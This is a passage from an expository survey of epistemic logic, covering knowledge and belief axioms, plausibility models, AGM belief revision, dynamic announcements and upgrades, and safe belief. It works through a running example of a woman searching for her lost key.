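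Lenzen keeps the other principles. By belief he means conviction, which is stronger than thinking something more likely than not. Lenzen holds that knowledge plainly implies conviction, and he compares claiming to know φ without being sure of it to a woman's claiming to be married to a bachelor. Given S4 for knowledge and KD45 for conviction, he can derive the principle that conviction implies conviction that one knows from two weaker assumptions. The first is that nobody who is convinced of φ is also convinced that she does not know φ. The second is that anyone who is convinced of φ knows that she is convinced of it, from which it follows that anyone who is not convinced of φ knows that she is not.

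These assumptions make conviction definable from knowledge. If she is convinced of φ, she is not convinced that she does not know φ, so she does not know that she does not know it. If she is not convinced of φ, she knows this, and therefore knows that she does not know φ. Hence:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ.

Bφ → BKφ now follows, because BKφ becomes ¬K¬KKφ, and KKφ is equivalent to Kφ in S4. The consistency of belief, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, becomes a principle about knowledge alone:

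¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ.

Adding this axiom to S4 gives S4.2, which is stronger than S4 and weaker than S5. Lenzen concludes that the logic of knowledge must be at least as strong as S4.2, while Hintikka held that it is exactly S4.

To set an upper limit on the strength of a logic of knowledge, Lenzen considers people who define knowledge as true conviction. The resulting logic is S4.4, which adds to S4 the axiom φ → (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ), or negative introspection restricted to truths. If φ is true and someone does not know it, then on this definition she is not convinced of it, and she can tell that she is not. The axiom does not apply to Columbus, whose conviction was false. But Lenzen argues that true conviction is not enough for knowledge, which would make S4.4 too strong. Someone may be certain that she will win Saturday's lottery because a fortune-teller said so, and then win, without having known that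 she would.

Logicians had described at least 25 systems between S4 and S5 by then. Lenzen finds that most of the axioms that distinguish them either have no clear meaning as claims about knowledge or look ad hoc. He settles on S4.2 as the likely logic of knowledge. Voorbraak (1991) supports this in *Generalized Kripke models for epistemic logic* by showing that one notion of justified true belief obeys exactly S4.2. Robert Stalnaker, whose axioms a later section sets out, also gives up negative introspection and arrives at the same system.

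### Restricting the step from knowledge to belief

In *The logic of objective knowledge and rational belief* (1991), Voorbraak also studied a notion of knowledge that keeps negative introspection but does not imply belief. Voorbraak combines this "objective knowledge", which obeys S5, with a KD45 notion of belief. Objective knowledge depends on the information an agent has received, whether or not she has taken it in. Aucher quotes Voorbraak's remark that the notion applies even to a thermostat. Step 3 of the collapse argument fails in that case, because a thermostat can carry information about the temperature without believing anything.

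Halpern argues that step 3 is also doubtful for people. The step applies "knowledge implies belief" to ¬Kφ, a formula that is itself about knowledge. The usual arguments for the principle, collected in Lenzen's survey, concern only formulas that contain neither K nor B, which Halpern calls objective. If knowledge is justified true belief, for example, it obviously implies belief. But it is much less clear what would justify someone's belief that she does not know φ, or whether such beliefs need any justification. Halpern therefore keeps the principle for objective formulas and for formulas about what the agent believes, but not for all formulas.

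To show that this is coherent, Halpern starts with a set W of worlds compatible with the agent's information and a nonempty subset W′ of worlds she takes seriously. The agent knows what is true throughout W and believes what is true throughout W′. When K occurs inside B, however, Halpern has it range only over W′, which represents an agent who believes that her knowledge and beliefs coincide. Suppose W = {w, v} and W′ = {v}, with p false at w and true at v. At w, she falsely believes p. She also believes that she knows p, because K inside B ranges only over v. Her information does not establish p, so K¬Kp is true, but B¬Kp is false. The collapse argument fails at step 3, while S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief and Bφ → BKφ remain valid.

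Aucher finds the restriction somewhat ad hoc at first sight and prefers to give up negative introspection. Another drawback is that the agent in the two-world example knows that she does not know p, yet believes that she does know it. This is understandable if K describes what her information settles, since people overlook the limits of their information. It is harder to accept if K describes her own view of what she knows.

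### The way out in plausibility models

Halpern wanted to find out what the collapse argument depends on, not to recommend the modified clause. He prefers the ordinary clause because it makes situations easier to model. Under that clause, K ranges over all of W even inside a belief, so Bφ → BKφ fails. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham, and Nir Friedman and Halpern had already used the ordinary clause. Plausibility models use it too, with the information cell as W and its most plausible worlds as W′.

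In the two-world example, she believes p because p is true at v, the more plausible world. But Kp is false at both v and w, since they are in the same cell and p is false at w. So she does not believe that she knows p. In general, Kφ has the same truth value throughout a cell. If it is false at the actual world, it is false at all the most plausible worlds in that cell, so she believes that she does not know φ.

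An agent who believes φ without knowing it therefore always believes that she does not know it, which Lenzen thought impossible. This would be strange if belief meant conviction, but belief in plausibility models is weaker. The woman who lost her key can sensibly say that she believes it is in the kitchen but does not know it. This fits Moses and Shoham's reading of belief, on which to believe φ is to know that φ follows from some assumption. Someone can rely on an assumption while being aware that it may be false.

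The drawback is that nobody in a plausibility model can be mistaken about what she irrevocably knows. Suppose a card player misreads a card and is sure that she knows what it is. If the model allows for misreading, her cell contains worlds where the card is a different one, so she does not know which card it is, and she knows that she does not. If the model excludes misreading, the case cannot arise. Neither model describes a player who is wrong about the card and wrongly believes that she knows it.

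K is therefore better suited to a partition of information than to the everyday word "know". Bonanno (2018), in *Logics for Belief as Maximally Plausible Possibility*, uses the word "certainty" for what such logics usually call knowledge, and cites van Benthem's distinction between hard and soft information. A player who sees the ace of spades on the table has hard information that nobody still holds it. An opponent's smile is soft information, because it makes it more likely that he has a trump, but he may have none. In everyday speech people claim to know many things that their information does not guarantee, and some of these claims are wrong. Safe belief, the second notion of knowledge that plausibility models offer, leaves room for such mistakes.

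### Defining knowledge from belief

Given the principles that connect K and B, we can ask whether an agent's beliefs determine what she knows. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, distinguish three ways beliefs might determine knowledge. They assume that belief obeys KD45, that knowledge implies belief, and that the agent knows what she believes.

- An explicit definition is a theorem of the form Kp ↔ δ, where δ is a formula without K.
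- Knowledge is implicitly defined if any two knowledge operators that obey the logic must be equivalent.
- Knowledge is reducible to belief if adding some formula Kp ↔ δ to the logic of belief yields every theorem of the combined logic, and no new theorems about belief alone.

They prove that an explicit definition exists exactly when knowledge is both implicitly defined and reducible. Neither S5 nor S4.4 meets both conditions:

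| Logic of knowledge | Implicitly defined? | Reducible to belief? | Explicitly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | yes | no | no |
| S4.4 | no | yes, as true belief | no |

The results for S4.4 also hold for weaker logics such as S4.2. Halpern and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that any of these logics is the right one for knowledge, since all their principles hold if knowledge is merely true belief. The objection shows that the axioms do not describe knowledge completely, but not that any of them is false. These logics do not define knowledge implicitly, so K can also be read as something stricter than true belief. If K is read as true belief, negative introspection fails for p exactly when the agent wrongly believes that she knows p, which happens exactly when she falsely believes p.

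Belief implicitly defines S5 knowledge because the belief relation determines the information cells. In a plausibility model, worlds in the same cell have the same most plausible worlds, and worlds in different cells have none in common. So two worlds are in the same cell if and only if the belief relation links both to some common world.

This reconstruction cannot be done with a formula about beliefs. Halpern and colleagues prove this with a model of three worlds, x, y and z. World x has a cell to itself, while y and z share one, with y more plausible than z. Every basic sentence is true at x and y and false at z. The only world accessible by belief from x is x, and the only one from y is y, so exactly the same formulas about belief are true at both. But Kp is true at x and false at y, because what she knows at y also depends on z, where p is false, even though her beliefs at y leave z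 out. So no formula built with B alone is equivalent to Kp.

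## What would she believe if she learned something new?

Plain belief depends only on the most plausible worlds of a cell. Conditional belief brings the rest of the ranking into the language. Call a world where ψ is true a ψ-world. Then:

B^ψφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every most plausible ψ-world in the cell of w.

The agent believes φ conditional on ψ, written B^ψφ, if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds where ψ is true. If ψ is a tautology, this condition excludes no worlds, so B^ψφ is the same as Bφ.

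### Conditional beliefs about the lost key

The woman who lost her key ranks the kitchen first, then the hall, the study and the bedroom. The key is in the study. Each of these conditions leaves a single most plausible world:

| Condition | Most plausible world | What she believes on that condition |
|---|---|---|
| not in the kitchen | h | in the hall, on the ground floor, no window |
| in neither the kitchen nor the hall | s | in the study, on the ground floor, a window |
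| not on the ground floor | b | in the bedroom, a window |
| in a room with a window | k | in the kitchen, on the ground floor |

Suppose someone truthfully tells her that the key is not in the kitchen. She rightly stops believing that it is there. But she also gives up her true belief that it is in a room with a window, because she now believes that it is in the hall, which has none. This is reasonable, since she believed that the room had a window only because she believed that the key was in the kitchen. Van Benthem and Smets discuss an example with the same structure under the title "Misleading with the truth", and note that philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists came across such cases independently. If she then learns that the key is not in the hall either, she regains her belief about the window. She keeps her belief about the ground floor throughout. The next section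 covers beliefs that no truth can overturn.

Conditional beliefs cannot be defined from K and B. If the hall and the bedroom swapped places in her ranking, every formula built with K and B would keep its truth value, but conditional on the key not being in the kitchen, she would believe it is in the bedroom rather than the hall.

K, on the other hand, is definable from conditional belief:

Kφ ↔ B^(¬φ)⊥.

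If she knows φ, her cell contains no ¬φ-worlds, so the contradiction ⊥ is trivially true at all the most plausible ¬φ-worlds. If she does not know φ, the cell contains at least one ¬φ-world. By well-foundedness, at least one of these is most plausible, and ⊥ is false there. The woman knows that the key is in the house, so her information excludes every world where it is in the car, and she believes everything on the condition that it is in the car.

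### Spheres and the postulates for revision

David Lewis used a similar clause for conditionals such as "if there were no moon, there would be no tides". He arranged worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar worlds innermost. "If φ were the case, ψ would be" is true when ψ holds at all the φ-worlds in the smallest sphere that contains any. Adam Grove instead put the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs at the centre. The woman's spheres are {k}, {k, h}, {k, h, s} and the whole cell. The smallest sphere containing a world where the key is not in the kitchen is {k, h}, and h is the only such world in it.

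Grove's aim was to model a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson had published in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on conditionals. AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set T, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. T + φ is the result of adding φ to T, together with whatever then follows. T \* φ is the result of revising T by φ, which may require giving something up. Eight postulates restrict revision, and each has a counterpart for conditional belief:

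| AGM postulate | Counterpart for conditional belief |
|---|---|
| 1. T \* φ contains its own consequences | B^φ(ψ → χ) → (B^φψ → B^φχ) |
| 2. Success: φ is in T \* φ | B^φφ |
| 3. T \* φ is included in T + φ | B^φψ → B(φ → ψ) |
| 4. Preservation: if ¬φ is not in T, T \* φ includes T + φ | ¬B¬φ → (B(φ → ψ) → B^φψ) |
| 5. Consistency: T \* φ is consistent unless φ is a contradiction | ¬K¬φ → ¬B^φ⊥ |
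| 6. Equivalent sentences lead to the same revision | if φ ↔ χ is a theorem, so is B^φψ ↔ B^χψ |
| 7. T \* (φ ∧ ψ) is included in (T \* φ) + ψ | B^(φ∧ψ)χ → B^φ(ψ → χ) |
| 8. If ¬ψ is not in T \* φ, T \* (φ ∧ ψ) includes (T \* φ) + ψ | ¬B^φ¬ψ → (B^φ(ψ → χ) → B^(φ∧ψ)χ) |

The third and fourth AGM postulates are special cases of the last two, with a tautology as the first condition. Only the fifth changes in translation. In AGM, an agent's beliefs become inconsistent only if the new sentence is a logical contradiction, but in a plausibility model this also happens if the sentence contradicts what she irrevocably knows.

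Grove proved in 1988 that revision by spheres satisfies the eight postulates, and that every operation satisfying them can be represented by some system of spheres. So anyone whose revisions satisfy the postulates revises as if she had a ranking of worlds.

AGM also covers contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief without accepting its negation. In the sphere model, she keeps the worlds she currently considers most plausible and adds the most plausible worlds where the belief is false. If the woman gives up "in the kitchen", she moves from {k} to {k, h} and believes only that the key is in one of those two rooms. If she then adds "not in the kitchen", she gets {h}, just as she would by revising directly. Isaac Levi proposed splitting revision into these two steps, contraction and then addition. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses plausibility orders for contraction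 too.

Board gives a complete set of axioms for conditional belief, developed for games in which a player's move may surprise an opponent. The axioms combine close relatives of the postulates with two further assumptions. The first is φ → ¬B^φ⊥, which means that learning a truth never makes her beliefs inconsistent. By the definition of K above, this amounts to K¬φ → ¬φ, the factivity of knowledge. The second is that she has full insight into her conditional beliefs, whatever she supposes: B^φψ → B^χB^φψ, with a matching principle for conditional beliefs she lacks. If B^φψ holds and χ is ¬B^φψ, then on condition χ she believes B^φψ by this principle and ¬B^φψ by Success. B^χ⊥ follows, which means that she knows B^φψ, as one would expect from models with a single order for each cell. In *Conditional Doxastic Models*, Baltag and Smets (2006) also prove completeness for a logic of conditional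 belief, and show that their models are equivalent to an epistemic version of AGM.

### Why ties and incomparability differ here

The eighth postulate has a consequence known as rational monotonicity:

(B^φχ ∧ ¬B^φ¬ψ) → B^(φ∧ψ)χ.

Under rational monotonicity, if she believes χ on the condition φ, and ψ is compatible with what she believes on that condition, then she still believes χ when ψ is added to the condition. Van Benthem and Smets state the principle more strongly: someone who believes p and q will still believe q after revising by ¬p. That version fails in the lost key example, where the woman loses her belief about the window when she gives up her belief that the key is in the kitchen. Rational monotonicity does not apply there, because "not in the kitchen" contradicts what she believed.

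The proof depends on the order being connected. Suppose the antecedent is true. Then ψ is true at some most plausible φ-world u. Let v be any most plausible world where φ and ψ are both true. Since u is not strictly above v, connectedness gives v ≽ u. If some φ-world were strictly above v, transitivity would place it strictly above u, which is impossible. So v is also a most plausible φ-world, and χ is true there.

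Without connectedness, the principle can fail. Suppose the woman has ruled out the study. She ranks the kitchen above the bedroom but cannot compare the hall with either. The most plausible worlds are k and h, so she believes that the key is on the ground floor, and "not in the kitchen" is compatible with her beliefs. If she learns that the key is not in the kitchen, only h and b remain. Neither is more plausible than the other, so she no longer believes that the key is on the ground floor.

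This is not obviously a mistake. Only the kitchen was more plausible than the bedroom, so once it is ruled out she has no reason to favour the ground floor. Whether rationality requires rational monotonicity therefore depends on whether a rational agent must be able to compare all the possibilities she leaves open. A weaker principle, often called cautious monotonicity, holds even if the order is not connected: if she believes both ψ and χ on the condition φ, she also believes χ on the condition φ ∧ ψ. It is among the axioms that John Burgess and Frank Veltman proved complete in the 1980s for conditionals on orders that need only be reflexive and transitive. Some revision principles also fail when belief is based on probability, as in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), which a later section discusses.

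### Supposing something and learning it

A conditional belief concerns the situation before the agent learns anything. Learning changes that situation, because her beliefs are part of it. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) distinguishes static revision, which conditional beliefs describe, from dynamic revision. Static revision gives her new view of how things were before she learned φ, and dynamic revision gives her view of how they are afterwards. Both give the same answer about where a key is, but they can give different answers about what she believes.

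Logicians express dynamic revision with an operator for truthful announcements:

The formula [!φ]ψ is true at w if and only if either φ is false at w or ψ is true at w after we delete every world where φ is false.

The following law reduces belief after an announcement to conditional belief before it:

[!φ]Bψ ↔ (φ → B^φ[!φ]ψ).

To see why, suppose φ is true at w. After the deletion, the cell of w contains only its former φ-worlds, in their old order. Its most plausible worlds are therefore the ones B^φ picked out before. She believes ψ after the announcement if ψ is true at each of these worlds in the new model, that is, if [!φ]ψ is true at each of them in the old model.

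If ψ is a factual sentence, one that contains no operators for knowledge or belief, the announcement does not change its truth value. The law then simplifies to [!φ]Bψ ↔ (φ → B^φψ). So the first row of the table describes what the woman will believe about the key if someone truthfully tells her it is not in the kitchen.

A similar law covers conditional beliefs after an announcement:

[!φ]B^αψ ↔ (φ → B^(φ∧[!φ]α)[!φ]ψ).

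These laws, with simpler ones for the other operators, let us rewrite any formula about announcements as one that doesn't mention announcements. Van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, summarizes this as "the epistemic present contains the epistemic future". The rewriting needs conditional belief in the language, because two agents with the same plain beliefs can respond differently to the same announcement. The rewriting also determines how she responds to a second announcement, whereas the AGM postulates mainly constrain one revision at a time.

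The operator [!φ] inside the first law matters when someone tells the woman about her own beliefs. Suppose a flatmate truthfully says, "The key is in the study and you do not believe that it is." Sentences of this form, p ∧ ¬Bp, are called Moore sentences after the philosopher G. E. Moore. This one is true only at s. After the announcement, s is the only world left, so she believes that the key is in the study. The announcement has therefore made the second half of the sentence false, and with it the whole sentence.

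She could not have come to believe the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬Bp in any case. If she did, she would believe p and ¬Bp, and by positive introspection also Bp, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. But she can believe it conditionally. The most plausible world where the sentence is true is s, and it is true there before anyone announces it. The Success postulate therefore holds for supposing, even with Moore sentences, but fails for learning. AGM avoids the problem because its belief sets contain no sentences about the agent's own beliefs.

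### The Ramsey test

In 1929 Frank Ramsey suggested that people who argue about "If A, will B?" add A hypothetically to what they know and then argue about B. Gärdenfors turned this into a condition on belief sets, in which A > B stands for "if A, then B":

A > B is in T if and only if B is in T \* A.

He proved that no revision operation can satisfy both this condition and the AGM postulates, except in trivial cases. They conflict because the test makes revision monotonic. If B is in T \* A, then A > B is in T and in any belief set T′ that contains T, so B is also in T′ \* A. Adding beliefs before a revision therefore never removes any from the result.

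An example shows why AGM cannot allow this. Someone has no idea whether the key is in the kitchen, the hall or the study. She could add "kitchen", "kitchen or hall", or "kitchen or study" to her beliefs. The first resulting belief set includes the other two, since "kitchen" entails both weaker statements. Each set is then revised by "hall or study". If she started from "kitchen or hall", Preservation makes her keep that belief, so she concludes that the key is in the hall and not in the study. If she started from "kitchen or study", she concludes that it is in the study and not in the hall. Monotonicity then requires her to draw both conclusions if she started from "kitchen". She would believe that the key is in the hall or the study, but in neither of them, which the consistency postulate forbids.

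The modal reply is that a conditional belief, B^AB, describes the agent's ranking and is not a belief in a conditional. Her ranking can change when she comes to believe something new. If she comes to believe "kitchen", she may therefore lack conditional beliefs that she would have had if she had only come to believe "kitchen or hall". So when belief sets contain conditional beliefs, the set that results from "kitchen" need not include the set that results from "kitchen or hall", and the argument for monotonicity fails. Baltag and colleagues take Gärdenfors's theorem to show that no conditional about the world alone, without reference to knowledge or belief, can satisfy the Ramsey test.

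A restricted version of the Ramsey test still holds: the announcement law for factual sentences, which links what she believes after learning φ to what she believed conditionally on φ. Levi took a similar approach, accepting the test but keeping conditionals out of belief sets. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no AGM-style account of conditional sentences has won general acceptance.

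### Deleting worlds or reordering them

An announcement deletes worlds permanently, which suits a source that cannot be wrong. If the flatmate may be mistaken, the woman should be able to accept the message and still change her mind later. Van Benthem defines two operations that reorder worlds without deleting any:

- Radical upgrade, ⇑φ, moves all the φ-worlds of a cell above all its ¬φ-worlds, and keeps the old order within each group.
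- Conservative upgrade, ↑φ, moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top, and leaves the order otherwise unchanged.

Neither changes what she irrevocably knows, and both allow the message to be false. Suppose the flatmate says that the key is not in the kitchen, and the woman then looks in the hall and sees that it is not there. Her response depends on how she took the message:

| Response to "not in the kitchen" | New order | Belief after she checks the hall |
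|---|---|---|
| Deletion | h ≻ s ≻ b | in the study |
| Radical upgrade | h ≻ s ≻ b ≻ k | in the study |
| Conservative upgrade | h ≻ k ≻ s ≻ b | in the kitchen |

All three responses first lead her to believe that the key is in the hall. They differ in the conditional beliefs they leave her with. For factual sentences, and provided she did not already know that φ is false, the rules are these:

- After ⇑φ, she believes ψ on the condition α if she previously believed ψ on the condition φ ∧ α. If she had ruled out φ ∧ α altogether, her old beliefs on the condition α remain.
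- After ↑φ, the rule is the same, except that her old beliefs on the condition α remain whenever α is false at all the most plausible φ-worlds.

In the example, φ is "not in the kitchen" and α is "not in the hall". She had not ruled out φ ∧ α, since s and b are both in her cell, so after a radical upgrade with φ, her belief given α moves to the study. After a conservative upgrade with φ, her belief given α returns to the kitchen, because α is false at h, the most plausible φ-world.

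Conservative upgrade looks odd here, because an empty hall is no reason to stop trusting the flatmate. But radical upgrade gives great weight to a single message, since it ranks even the most far-fetched φ-world above every ¬φ-world. Both upgrades give the same beliefs after one revision, so the AGM postulates cannot decide between them. The best-known requirements for repeated revision, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997, cannot decide either. They require the φ-worlds to keep their old order relative to one another, and the ¬φ-worlds likewise, and both upgrades do this. The choice has to depend on how far she trusts the source.

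Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, uses numbers instead of an order. Each world has a degree, with 0 for the most plausible. The paper compares six revision rules, five of them from earlier work by van Ditmarsch. Suppose k, h, s and b have degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mildest rule adds 1 to the degree of every world where the message is false, then shifts all the degrees so that the lowest is 0. After "not in the kitchen", k and h are tied at 0, so the woman does not come to believe the message, and Success fails.

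Four of the six rules satisfy adapted versions of the AGM postulates. Camargo rejects three of the four for other reasons. One deletes worlds, so the agent cannot later accept the opposite message. Another erases all her earlier preferences once she has accepted a sentence and then its negation. The third can bring worlds where the message is false closer to the top than before. The fourth is a numerical form of radical upgrade, which gives the degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3 to h, s, b and k. The comparison does not include conservative upgrade, so it does not show that radical upgrade is better.

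## What is safe belief, and how does it differ from knowledge and from true belief?

The woman truly believes two things about her key: that it is on the ground floor and that it is in a room with a window. When she learned that it was not in the kitchen, she lost the belief about the window but kept the one about the ground floor. Her belief about the ground floor is an example of safe belief, written □φ:

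□φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that v ≽ w.

Safe belief requires the agent to be right about the actual world and every world she finds at least as plausible. She compares only worlds in the same cell, so the clause does not need to mention the cell. In *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, editors Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge describe safe belief as belief that persists when the agent revises by any true information.

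### Attitudes towards the lost key

The key is in the study, and she ranks the worlds k ≻ h ≻ s ≻ b. The worlds at least as plausible as s are k, h and s. The key is on the ground floor in all three, so she safely believes that it is. She does not know it, because her cell also contains b, where the key is not on the ground floor. Her belief that the key is in a room with a window is true at s but not safe, because the hall has no window.

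| Proposition | True at s? | Known (K)? | Safely believed (□)? | Strongly believed? | Believed (B)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the house | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| on the ground floor | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| in a room with a window | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| in the kitchen | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| in the study | yes | no | no | no | no |

An agent strongly believes φ if φ is true somewhere in her cell and every φ-world there is strictly more plausible than every world where φ is false. The woman strongly believes that the key is in the kitchen, because k ranks above the other three worlds. Strong belief can therefore be false. Unlike the other attitudes, it also doesn't always extend to what a claim entails. If the key is in the kitchen, it is in a room with a window, yet she strongly believes only the first claim. The key is also in a room with a window at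 s and b, but both rank below h, where it is not in such a room.

Safe beliefs need not be strong either. If the key were in the hall, she would safely believe that it is not in the study, since this is true at h and k. But this proposition is also true at b, which ranks below s, so she would not strongly believe it.

Knowledge implies safe belief because every world at least as plausible as w is in the cell of w. Safe belief implies belief because the most plausible worlds are among those at least as plausible as w. If u is in Best(w), then w is not strictly more plausible than u, so u ≽ w by connectedness.

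The less plausible the agent finds the actual world, the fewer safe beliefs she has, and the closer safe belief moves from true belief to knowledge. At k, only k itself is at least as plausible, so all her beliefs are safe. At b, every world in the cell is at least as plausible, so she safely believes only what she irrevocably knows.

### Surviving every truth

The definition of □ mentions only the order, but safe belief has an equivalent description in terms of conditional belief:

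The agent safely believes φ at w, written □φ, if and only if, for every proposition X that is true at w, the agent believes φ conditional on X.

Here X is any set of worlds that contains w, and she believes φ conditional on X if φ is true at all the most plausible worlds of X in her cell. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose □φ is true at w and X contains w. Let v be a most plausible world of X in the cell. Since w is in X, it is not strictly above v, so connectedness gives v ≽ w. Hence φ is true at v.
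- Suppose □φ is false at w. Then φ is false at some world v with v ≽ w. Let X be {w, v}. Since w is not strictly above v, v is a most plausible world of X, and φ is false there. So she does not believe φ conditional on X, although X is true at w.

For the belief about the window, v is h and X is {h, s}, the proposition that the key is in the hall or the study. X is true, and conditional on X she believes that the key is in the hall, so she loses her belief about the window. Conditioning on a true proposition never removes her belief about the ground floor.

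Robert Stalnaker used the condition about all true propositions as a definition, and called the resulting attitude knowledge. The other attitudes have similar descriptions:

| Attitude to φ at w | She believes φ conditional on |
|---|---|
| Belief | the trivial proposition, true at every world |
| Safe belief | every proposition true at w |
| Strong belief, if φ is true somewhere in the cell | every proposition true together with φ at some world of the cell |
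| Irrevocable knowledge | every proposition, true or false |

If she does not know φ, then φ is false at some world v of the cell, and she does not believe φ conditional on {v}. If she strongly believes φ, and X and φ are both true at some world u of the cell, then every world of X where φ is false is less plausible than u, so φ is true at all the most plausible worlds of X. If she does not strongly believe φ, some world v where φ is false is at least as plausible as some world u where φ is true, and she does not believe φ conditional on {u, v}. Learning that the key is not in the kitchen overturns her strong belief that it is, because no world makes both true.

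### Why the conditions must be sets of worlds

The theorem about safe belief can fail if we consider only conditions that some sentence expresses. Suppose the only basic sentence in the language is "the key is in a room with a window", and the only operators are K and conditional belief. The basic sentence is true at both k and s, and what she knows and conditionally believes is the same throughout her cell, so every formula of this language has the same truth value at k and s. Any formula true at s is therefore also true at k, the most plausible world, and conditional on that formula she believes that there is a window. No formula true at s can overturn this belief, although the set {h, s} does.

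The same example shows that we cannot define □ from K and conditional belief. At k she safely believes that there is a window, but at s she does not, and no formula in the language with K and conditional belief distinguishes the two worlds. Andersen and colleagues prove that a language with K and □ is strictly more expressive than one with K and conditional belief.

Adding □ to the language supplies the missing condition. "She does not safely believe that there is a window" is true at h, s and b, of which h is the most plausible. If someone truthfully told her that this belief was unsafe, she would delete k, conclude that the key was in the hall, and give up the belief.

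This works for any unsafe belief. Suppose □φ is false at w, and let x be one of the most plausible worlds in the cell at which □φ is false. Then φ is false at some y ≽ x. By factivity, □φ is false at y too, so y is also one of the most plausible worlds where □φ is false. She therefore does not believe φ conditional on ¬□φ. With □ in the language, we can state the theorem with formulas after all, but we can't use it to define □, because one of the conditions already contains □.

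### Announcements and misleading messages

If φ is a factual sentence and she safely believes it (□φ), she would still believe it after every truthful announcement, because what she believes after an announcement is what she believed conditionally on it before. This can fail when φ is about her own beliefs, so the theorem can't be restated in terms of learning for all sentences. Let φ be "she does not believe that the key is in the study". This is true throughout her cell, so she knows it and therefore safely believes it. If the flatmate then announces the Moore sentence from the previous section, that the key is in the study and she does not believe it, φ becomes false and she no longer believes it.

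However, she does believe φ conditional on the same Moore sentence. Krister Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic (DDL) has operators for revision in its language. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014) argue in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* that earlier work on this logic overlooked the difference between supposing a sentence and learning it. That work required an agent to believe a sentence after revising by it, even when the sentence is about her own beliefs.

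The law for safe belief after an announcement is simpler than the one for conditional belief:

[!φ]□ψ ↔ (φ → □[!φ]ψ).

Announcing a φ that is true at w deletes the ¬φ-worlds and leaves the order of the others unchanged. The worlds at least as plausible as w afterwards are therefore the φ-worlds that were at least as plausible before, so a safe belief in a factual ψ remains safe. An announcement can also make an unsafe belief safe. If she learns that the key is in neither the kitchen nor the hall, only s and b remain, and she then safely believes that it is in a room with a window.

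A false message can destroy a safe belief, even though it cannot touch irrevocable knowledge. Suppose the flatmate mistakenly says that the key is in the bedroom, and she trusts him enough to make a radical upgrade, which puts all the worlds where the message is true on top. Her order becomes b ≻ k ≻ h ≻ s. She still knows that the key is in the house, but no longer believes that it is on the ground floor. Demey gives a general law for such cases. When ψ is factual, it reduces to this:

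[⇑φ]□ψ ↔ (φ → □(φ → ψ)) ∧ (¬φ → (□(¬φ → ψ) ∧ K(φ → ψ))).

If φ is true at w, the upgrade puts no new worlds level with w or above it, so her safe beliefs about facts stay safe. If φ is false at w, every φ-world in the cell ends up above w, however implausible it was before. She then safely believes ψ only if ψ is true at all of those worlds, which is why the second half of the law contains K.

### Why she can be wrong about which beliefs are safe

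Safe belief is factive (□φ → φ) because every world is at least as plausible as itself. It also satisfies positive introspection (□φ → □□φ). Suppose □φ is true at w, and let v ≽ w. If u ≽ v, then u ≽ w by transitivity, so φ is true at u. Therefore □φ is true at v. Since v was any world at least as plausible as w, □□φ is true at w.

Negative introspection, ¬□φ → □¬□φ, fails at b. Let g be "the key is on the ground floor". At b, the key is in the bedroom, so g is false and she does not safely believe it. But □g is true at k, h and s, which are all more plausible than b, so □¬□g is false at b.

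At b, she even believes that she safely believes g, because □g is true at k, her most plausible world. This belief is mistaken, whereas no agent in a plausibility model ever wrongly believes that she irrevocably knows something. According to Van Benthem and Smets, negative introspection fails because safe belief depends partly on the agent's present information and partly on what might happen as her inquiry continues, and she has no special access to the latter.

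The mistake does not require the belief itself to be false. At s, she truly believes that the key is in a room with a window, and wrongly believes that this belief is safe. In fact she takes all her beliefs to be safe:

Bφ → B□φ.

If φ is true at every world in Best(w), then so is □φ. For any world u in Best(w), the worlds at least as plausible as u are also in Best(w), so φ is true at all of them and □φ is true at u.

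With □ in place of K, this is one of the four principles that together collapsed belief into knowledge in an earlier section. Two of the others also hold for □: safe belief implies belief, and beliefs are consistent. The fourth, negative introspection, fails for □, which is enough to prevent the collapse. If "know" means safe belief, plausibility models can therefore describe the card player who misreads a card and is wrongly convinced that she knows what it is. The world where the card is what it seems to be is the most plausible, and the actual world is less plausible.

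She has some knowledge about which of her attitudes are safe. If she does not believe φ, she knows that she does not safely believe it, because she knows what she fails to believe and safe belief implies belief. But to know that a belief is safe, she must irrevocably know that it is true, since K□φ is equivalent to Kφ. K□φ implies Kφ because □ is factive. Conversely, Kφ implies KKφ, which implies K□φ because knowledge implies safe belief. So at s, where "on the ground floor" is safe but not known, she does not know that it is safe.

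### The logic of knowledge and safe belief

Factivity and positive introspection, together with closure under implication, make □ an S4 operator. Connectedness adds another principle:

□(□φ → ψ) ∨ □(□ψ → φ).

S4 with this axiom is called S4.3. To see why the axiom holds, suppose both halves are false at w. Then some u ≽ w has □φ true and ψ false, and some v ≽ w has □ψ true and φ false. By connectedness, v ≽ u or u ≽ v. If v ≽ u, then φ is true at v because □φ is true at u, which contradicts the choice of v. If u ≽ v, then ψ is true at u because □ψ is true at v, which contradicts the choice of u.

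The axiom can fail if she cannot compare some of her worlds. Suppose she ranks the kitchen and the hall above the study but cannot compare them with each other. Let φ be "in the kitchen" and ψ "in the hall". At k, □φ is true and ψ is false, and at h, □ψ is true and φ is false. Since both worlds are above s, both halves of the axiom are false at s.

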